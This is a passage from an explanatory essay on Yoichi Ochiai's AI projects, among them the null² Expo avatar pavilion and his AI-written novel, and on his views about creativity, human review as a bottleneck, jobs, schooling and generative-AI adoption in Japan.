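null² was far more popular than it had room for. In early May 2025 Ochiai estimated that 50,000 to 60,000 people a day came to the area around it, while only 2,000 to 3,000 got inside. That is between one in 17 and one in 30. If admissions stayed at that level for all 184 days of the Expo, between about 370,000 and 550,000 people saw the interior. Many more saw the moving façade, which Ochiai had designed to work as a sculpture for people without a ticket.

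The editors of the design magazine *Casa Brutus* ranked null² first among the Expo's pavilions, and it won a silver award at the Japan Space Design Awards. Kou Minamishima, a curator at the Yokohama Museum of Art, admired how the building served as a display while remaining a physical object. In October 2025, shortly before the Expo closed, a crowdfunding campaign to move the pavilion passed its first target of 100 million yen within 23 hours. In March 2026 Ochiai announced a new work, null⁴, for the 2027 horticultural expo in Yokohama.

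This is good evidence that people liked the pavilion, but it does not show how much of that was due to the avatars rather than the mirrors, robots and architecture. In his paper, Ochiai calls the experience "profound" and expects the avatars to deepen self-awareness, but he includes no measurements of visitors' reactions. He leaves those and many technical details to later research. The digital human debates offer some support for his expectation, since several students reflected on their own thinking. However, they had spent six months building their characters, while a visitor to null² might have spent a few minutes with their avatar.

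In the null² paper, Ochiai writes that the app "precisely" models users' personality traits. His experience with the novel gives a further reason to doubt this. A year later, he told Real Sound that a model trained on dozens of his books could produce only parody, and that his individuality emerged after he had gathered hundreds of millions of characters of text, including private messages. A short conversation requires less of a model than a novel does, and a familiar face and voice make an avatar much easier to recognise. But if Ochiai is right about how much text it took to capture his individuality, most visitors to null² met an avatar that looked like them but had a fairly generic personality.

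## Public statements: creativity, work and Japan's adoption of AI

Less than a year after ChatGPT appeared, Ochiai contributed the opening chapter to *ChatGPTは神か悪魔か* ("Is ChatGPT a god or a devil?"), a collection by seven writers (Ochiai, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2023). The chapter's title translates as "In 'digital nature', humans become vectors and only their posthumous names remain". A vector is an ordered list of numbers, like the embeddings his laboratory used to compare GPT-4's answers. A posthumous name, or *kaimyō*, is the name a Buddhist temple gives to someone who has died.

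The title suggests a world in which a person is a position in a statistical space and a name is a label for that position. Enthusiasts do not usually promote a technology this way, but the title may not be a lament, because Ochiai had wanted to move beyond human-centred thinking since at least 2017.

### Creative work

By September 2026 Ochiai was putting more weight on what makes people different from one another. He told Real Sound he had learned from his novel that anyone who wants individual prose from a model has to gather raw data and build an unusual dataset. This is compatible with his earlier view that a person can be reduced to numbers, since those numbers can still be unique to that person. In the novel, he still treats a human being as a computing device with a brain and a body. The main change between 2023 and 2026 is that he had tried the reduction on himself and found out how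 much data it took.

In the title of his chapter in the same 2023 collection, the business writer Shu Yamaguchi calls for the courage to depart from the median. Ochiai's early drafts were literally close to the median, as they read like typical AI prose. He solved this by changing the training data, which very few writers can do. Anyone can try to follow the advice in Yamaguchi's title, which is about how people should think and act.

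The philosopher Shannon Vallor makes a more basic objection to creative AI in *The AI Mirror*, which Uehara (2026) summarises in *ＡＩと想像力* ("AI and imagination"), a review of three books for the *Asahi Shimbun*. Vallor argues that an AI system's output reflects the statistically dominant patterns in existing data, and that people then use this image of the past as a guide to the future. But problems such as climate change call for approaches that nobody has tried, so in her view relying on AI weakens people's imagination and ability to improvise just when they need both.

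Ochiai's novel illustrates this argument well. The model used for it learned from his past writing, and in the plot an AI gives a man advice about his life. A reader who took that advice seriously would be relying on Ochiai's past writing for guidance about the future.

Still, the claim that "AI only reflects the past" is too strong. A model can produce a sentence that nobody has written before. Where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and programming, developers can train a model to find what works, not just what resembles its examples, and AI systems have produced new results in both fields. Fiction has no such check, and Ochiai trained his model towards his own style and judged the results by whether the prose felt good to read. The objection therefore applies more to the novel than to AI in general.

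Ochiai's flat first drafts also support part of it. Additional training moved the model away from patterns common in everyone's writing and towards those common in his. This answers the complaint that AI prose is generic, but it doesn't show that the model can write something he would not have thought of.

Vallor thinks people and their tools shape each other, and that people could use AI to imagine a humane future if they put tolerance ahead of efficiency. She draws on Confucian ideas about respect and affection, and on recent science fiction with AI characters. A novel in which a man confides in an AI could help people imagine such a future, no matter who wrote its sentences.

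The media theorist Lev Manovich and the philosopher Emanuele Arielli hold views closer to Ochiai's. In *Artificial Aesthetics*, as Uehara describes it, they discuss the "new Rembrandt" that an AI system made after learning from the painter's works. They treat the picture as one instance of an essence the system had extracted. Someone who has seen it can look at a real Rembrandt and imagine the countless others he might have painted, an ability they call counterfactual imagination.

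On this view, *Everything Is Made of Computation* is one of many novels Ochiai could have written, and the model that could produce the rest is more interesting than the book. This fits how he worked, since he had the system write the book repeatedly and rejected versions. Manovich and Arielli also suggest that people might eventually stop caring who the author is. The novel shows no sign of this yet, as its publisher uses Ochiai's name to sell it.

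An earlier Japanese project raised the question of novelty by using generative AI to help make a new instalment of the late Osamu Tezuka's manga *Black Jack*. Professor Matsubara described the project in a University of Tokyo discussion. He accepted that the new characters and stories came from an algorithm working on past data, but argued that the result counts as a new creative work, adding a layer to Tezuka's own, if the audience feels there is something novel in it.

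Anyone can run Matsubara's test by asking readers, but a reader who has read little Tezuka will find more of the result new than an expert will.

### Work and the human bottleneck

On an edition of *Weekly Ochiai* broadcast after AI agents had become common, Ochiai said people were becoming "the bottleneck" because AI could produce more than they could keep up with. He had long used AI for programming, but he said agents were changing things. He was receiving so many academic papers to review that he thought AI must be writing them, and there were too few human reviewers. Programmers on GitHub, a site where people share and edit code, were receiving more proposed changes than they could handle, so AI was handling them. He also said that if AI composes music endlessly, nobody has time to hear it all.

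This follows even if AI does its part perfectly. Suppose a programmer spends eight hours writing a program and a colleague spends two hours reviewing it. If AI cuts the writing to one hour, the total falls from ten hours to three, so the writing is eight times faster but the whole job is only about 3.3 times faster. Even if writing took no time, the job would be only five times faster. And if the programmer uses the time saved to write more, they can write eight programs in an eight-hour day, which would take 16 hours to review.

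His three examples differ in how much the overload matters. Every paper sent to a journal and every proposed change to a program needs a decision, so a backlog does harm. Songs don't all need to be heard, and long before generative AI there was more recorded music than anyone could hear in a lifetime. People managed with recommendations, critics and friends. Musicians now face more competition for the same hours of listening, which is a problem of income and attention more than of a backlog.

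The 2023 paper on language objects aimed to spare people the work of writing code. On the broadcast, Ochiai instead described reading and judging as the hard part, because making things had become so easy. This also complicates the division of work he described in 2025, in which machines carried out designs and people chose among the results, because people would have too much to choose from.

Tomohiro Inoue, an economist at Komazawa University who also wrote for the 2023 collection, expects that step to create jobs. In *なぜ AI 時代にディレクションワークが爆発的に増大するか？* ("Why will direction work grow explosively in the age of AI?"), Inoue (2025) argues that the work of directing will grow rapidly. The company manager who wrote a novel with Claude did this work and found it laborious. If directing AI takes that much effort, there could be a lot of this work.

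But the boom could end if AI takes over the reviewing too. Ochiai said this was already happening on GitHub, where teams give code review to AI when people can't keep up. He went further with his novel, setting the rules himself and having AI do all the revising. A company that copied this approach would need someone to set the aims and take responsibility for the outcome, but one person could cover a lot of output. Direction work would then become more important without employing many people.

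The Japanese figures available from early in the boom measure exposure rather than job loss. Works (2024), the magazine of the Recruit Works Institute, reported in early 2024 that generative AI could now replace even non-routine tasks and that this would affect 9.3 million people, about one in seven of Japan's workers. That figure includes people whose jobs would change as well as those who would lose them.

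The company cases in the same issue show how different those effects can be. Two of them remove tasks that people do. The broadcaster Nippon TV and the IT company NTT Data automated the simple work of blurring images and cut it by 90 percent, and CyberAgent, an internet company, aimed to reduce its operational work by 60 percent in three years. The third case spreads a skill in a country that is short of carers. Shizuoka University and the care provider Aoi Care used AI to model how expert carers work, so that other homes could learn from them.

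In 2018 Ochiai forecast that experts would lose work to the engineers who build AI. The care project fits this forecast only loosely, because the engineers needed the experts' knowledge and the carers still do the caring. Blurring images is closer to what he then called uniform work, which he expected machines to take over. His later argument about bottlenecks adds a problem the 2018 book did not cover, that people can keep their jobs but lose control of their working day because too much arrives for them to check.

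Ochiai's experience applies only partly to other people's work, because he programs, runs a laboratory and could afford to train a model. Real Sound notes that most people improve only the harness and the loop, because changing an LLM itself is expensive. An office worker who wants a chatbot to sound less generic has only a prompt and perhaps some example documents.

### Learning and schools

In May 2024 Ochiai published *2035年の人間の条件* ("The human condition in 2035"), a book of conversations with his former teacher Jun Rekimoto (Rekimoto and Ochiai, 2024). Rekimoto is a University of Tokyo professor who also works at Sony's computer science research company and built early augmented reality and multi-touch systems. In its description of the book, the publisher advertises claims that AI widens gaps in intelligence and that ChatGPT is a personal tutor, along with an attack on the argument that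 trigonometry is useless. These are themes of the whole dialogue, so they can't safely be attributed to Ochiai alone.

The first two claims are compatible if a cheap tutor for everyone, which might be expected to narrow gaps, helps some students more than others. A curious student who asks why an answer is right can learn faster than a class of 40 would allow, while a student who has the same tutor do the homework can learn nothing, so the gap between them grows.

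The same argument supports learning trigonometry. A model can do the calculation, but the student has to recognise that a question about a sound wave or a 3D scene involves angles. Ochiai's early work with ultrasound depended on this kind of mathematics. A contributor to Works similarly argued that AI's plausibility is a major drawback and that people need good reading comprehension to interpret the world for themselves.

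This is a moderate position on education, and it agrees with most of what Ochiai wrote in 2018 about uniform schooling and the need to keep learning. A tutor that adapts to each pupil removes one reason for uniform lessons, but not the inequality that Tanabe raised in criticizing the 2018 book. If AI does widen gaps in intelligence, the divide between the "AI+BI" and "AI+VC" groups would grow.

His laboratory's research can't show whether the gap widens. The groups in the arcade study were too small to compare, and the school students in the digital human debates had volunteered for months of extra work, so they were the kind of students who would gain most from a tutor.

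### Adoption in Japan

On *Weekly Ochiai*, Ochiai asked what will become of people once AI enters the communication between them, and he connected this with digital democracy, the use of digital tools in public decisions. He took adoption as given and asked about its effects, though his government posts might suggest that he mainly wants Japan to adopt AI faster.

In 2023 many Japanese leaders were still worried about adoption itself. The economy ministry called that moment the "last chance" for the country's industries to achieve a digital transformation. The Japan Times, looking back on the year, reported these early measures:

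| People asked | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 238 respondents to a PwC survey, spring 2023 | Had they used generative AI? | 10% had |
| 912 respondents to a PwC survey, autumn 2023 | Had they used generative AI? | 73% had |
| Audience at a SoftBank event, October 2023 | Did they use ChatGPT almost every day for work? | Fewer than 10% did |
| 433 Yokosuka city staff, after a one-month trial | Did ChatGPT improve efficiency? | About 80% thought so |

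This evidence describes the start of adoption, not its present level. The jump between the two PwC surveys is too large to take at face value, since PwC may have reached different kinds of people each time. The show of hands at SoftBank is even rougher, but it usefully distinguishes people who had tried a chatbot from those who depended on one.

Yokosuka, the first Japanese municipality to try ChatGPT in its administration, gives a better idea of ordinary use. About 3,800 people work for the city, and roughly one in nine (433) answered its survey. Enthusiasts were probably more likely to reply. After the trial, the city processed about 20 million characters a month with ChatGPT, as much as Ochiai's entire output on X. That is an average of about 260 characters, or a short paragraph, per employee per working day.

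The city used newsletters, training sessions and contests just to keep use at that level. An official, Kohei Ota, said that staff in other municipalities often started out keen and then lost interest. So access was a small part of the problem. Employees at the electronics company NEC were cautious at first, but more than 20,000 of them used an in-house system within months of its launch, partly to prepare documents and take minutes.

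Shimpei Miyoshi of PwC Consulting warned that doing a task faster won't help productivity if the task has little value. Ochiai's argument about bottlenecks strengthens this warning. Yokosuka's fire department saved time by using ChatGPT to draft documents that its staff found slow to write. But somebody still has to read them, and an office that can write reports faster may ask for more of them.

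The same thing could happen in public life. A city that receives 100 comments on a plan can have an official read each one. If residents use AI to write 10,000, the city will need AI to summarise them, so AI will be both writing and reading the comments. Vallor's mirror is a serious worry here, because a summary that keeps the dominant patterns can leave out the comment from the one resident who noticed that the new road floods. A city can guard against this by letting people inspect the original comments and having officials read a random sample, though officials still won't be able to read them all.

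### Superintelligence, regulation and copyright

Ochiai's remarks on overload and individuality do not amount to a view on superintelligence, loss of control or regulation. His description of people as a bottleneck could equally lead to a demand for slower machines or for people to get out of the way, and his question about what will become of humanity does not show whether he favors either.

Others in his circle have given more definite dates. Inoue noted in 2025 that forecasts for general-purpose AI, which could handle the full range of human intellectual tasks, were moving earlier each year and converging on 2027. He advised readers not to accept these forecasts uncritically, but thought its arrival in 2027 would not be surprising. That date has not yet passed, but his description of 2025 as the first year of AI agents has held up well. Agents now carry out long programming tasks and have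 become a subject of Ochiai's own programme.

Ochiai's approach to copyright, too, is clearer from his practice than from any position he has declared. He trained the novel's model mainly on his own writing and speech, which avoided the dispute that *Black Jack* raised over who should receive credit for a work made from another artist's characters. This solution covers only the additional training. The base model had already learned from other people's writing, and although Ochiai is willing to have a model imitate him, he cannot give permission on their behalf.
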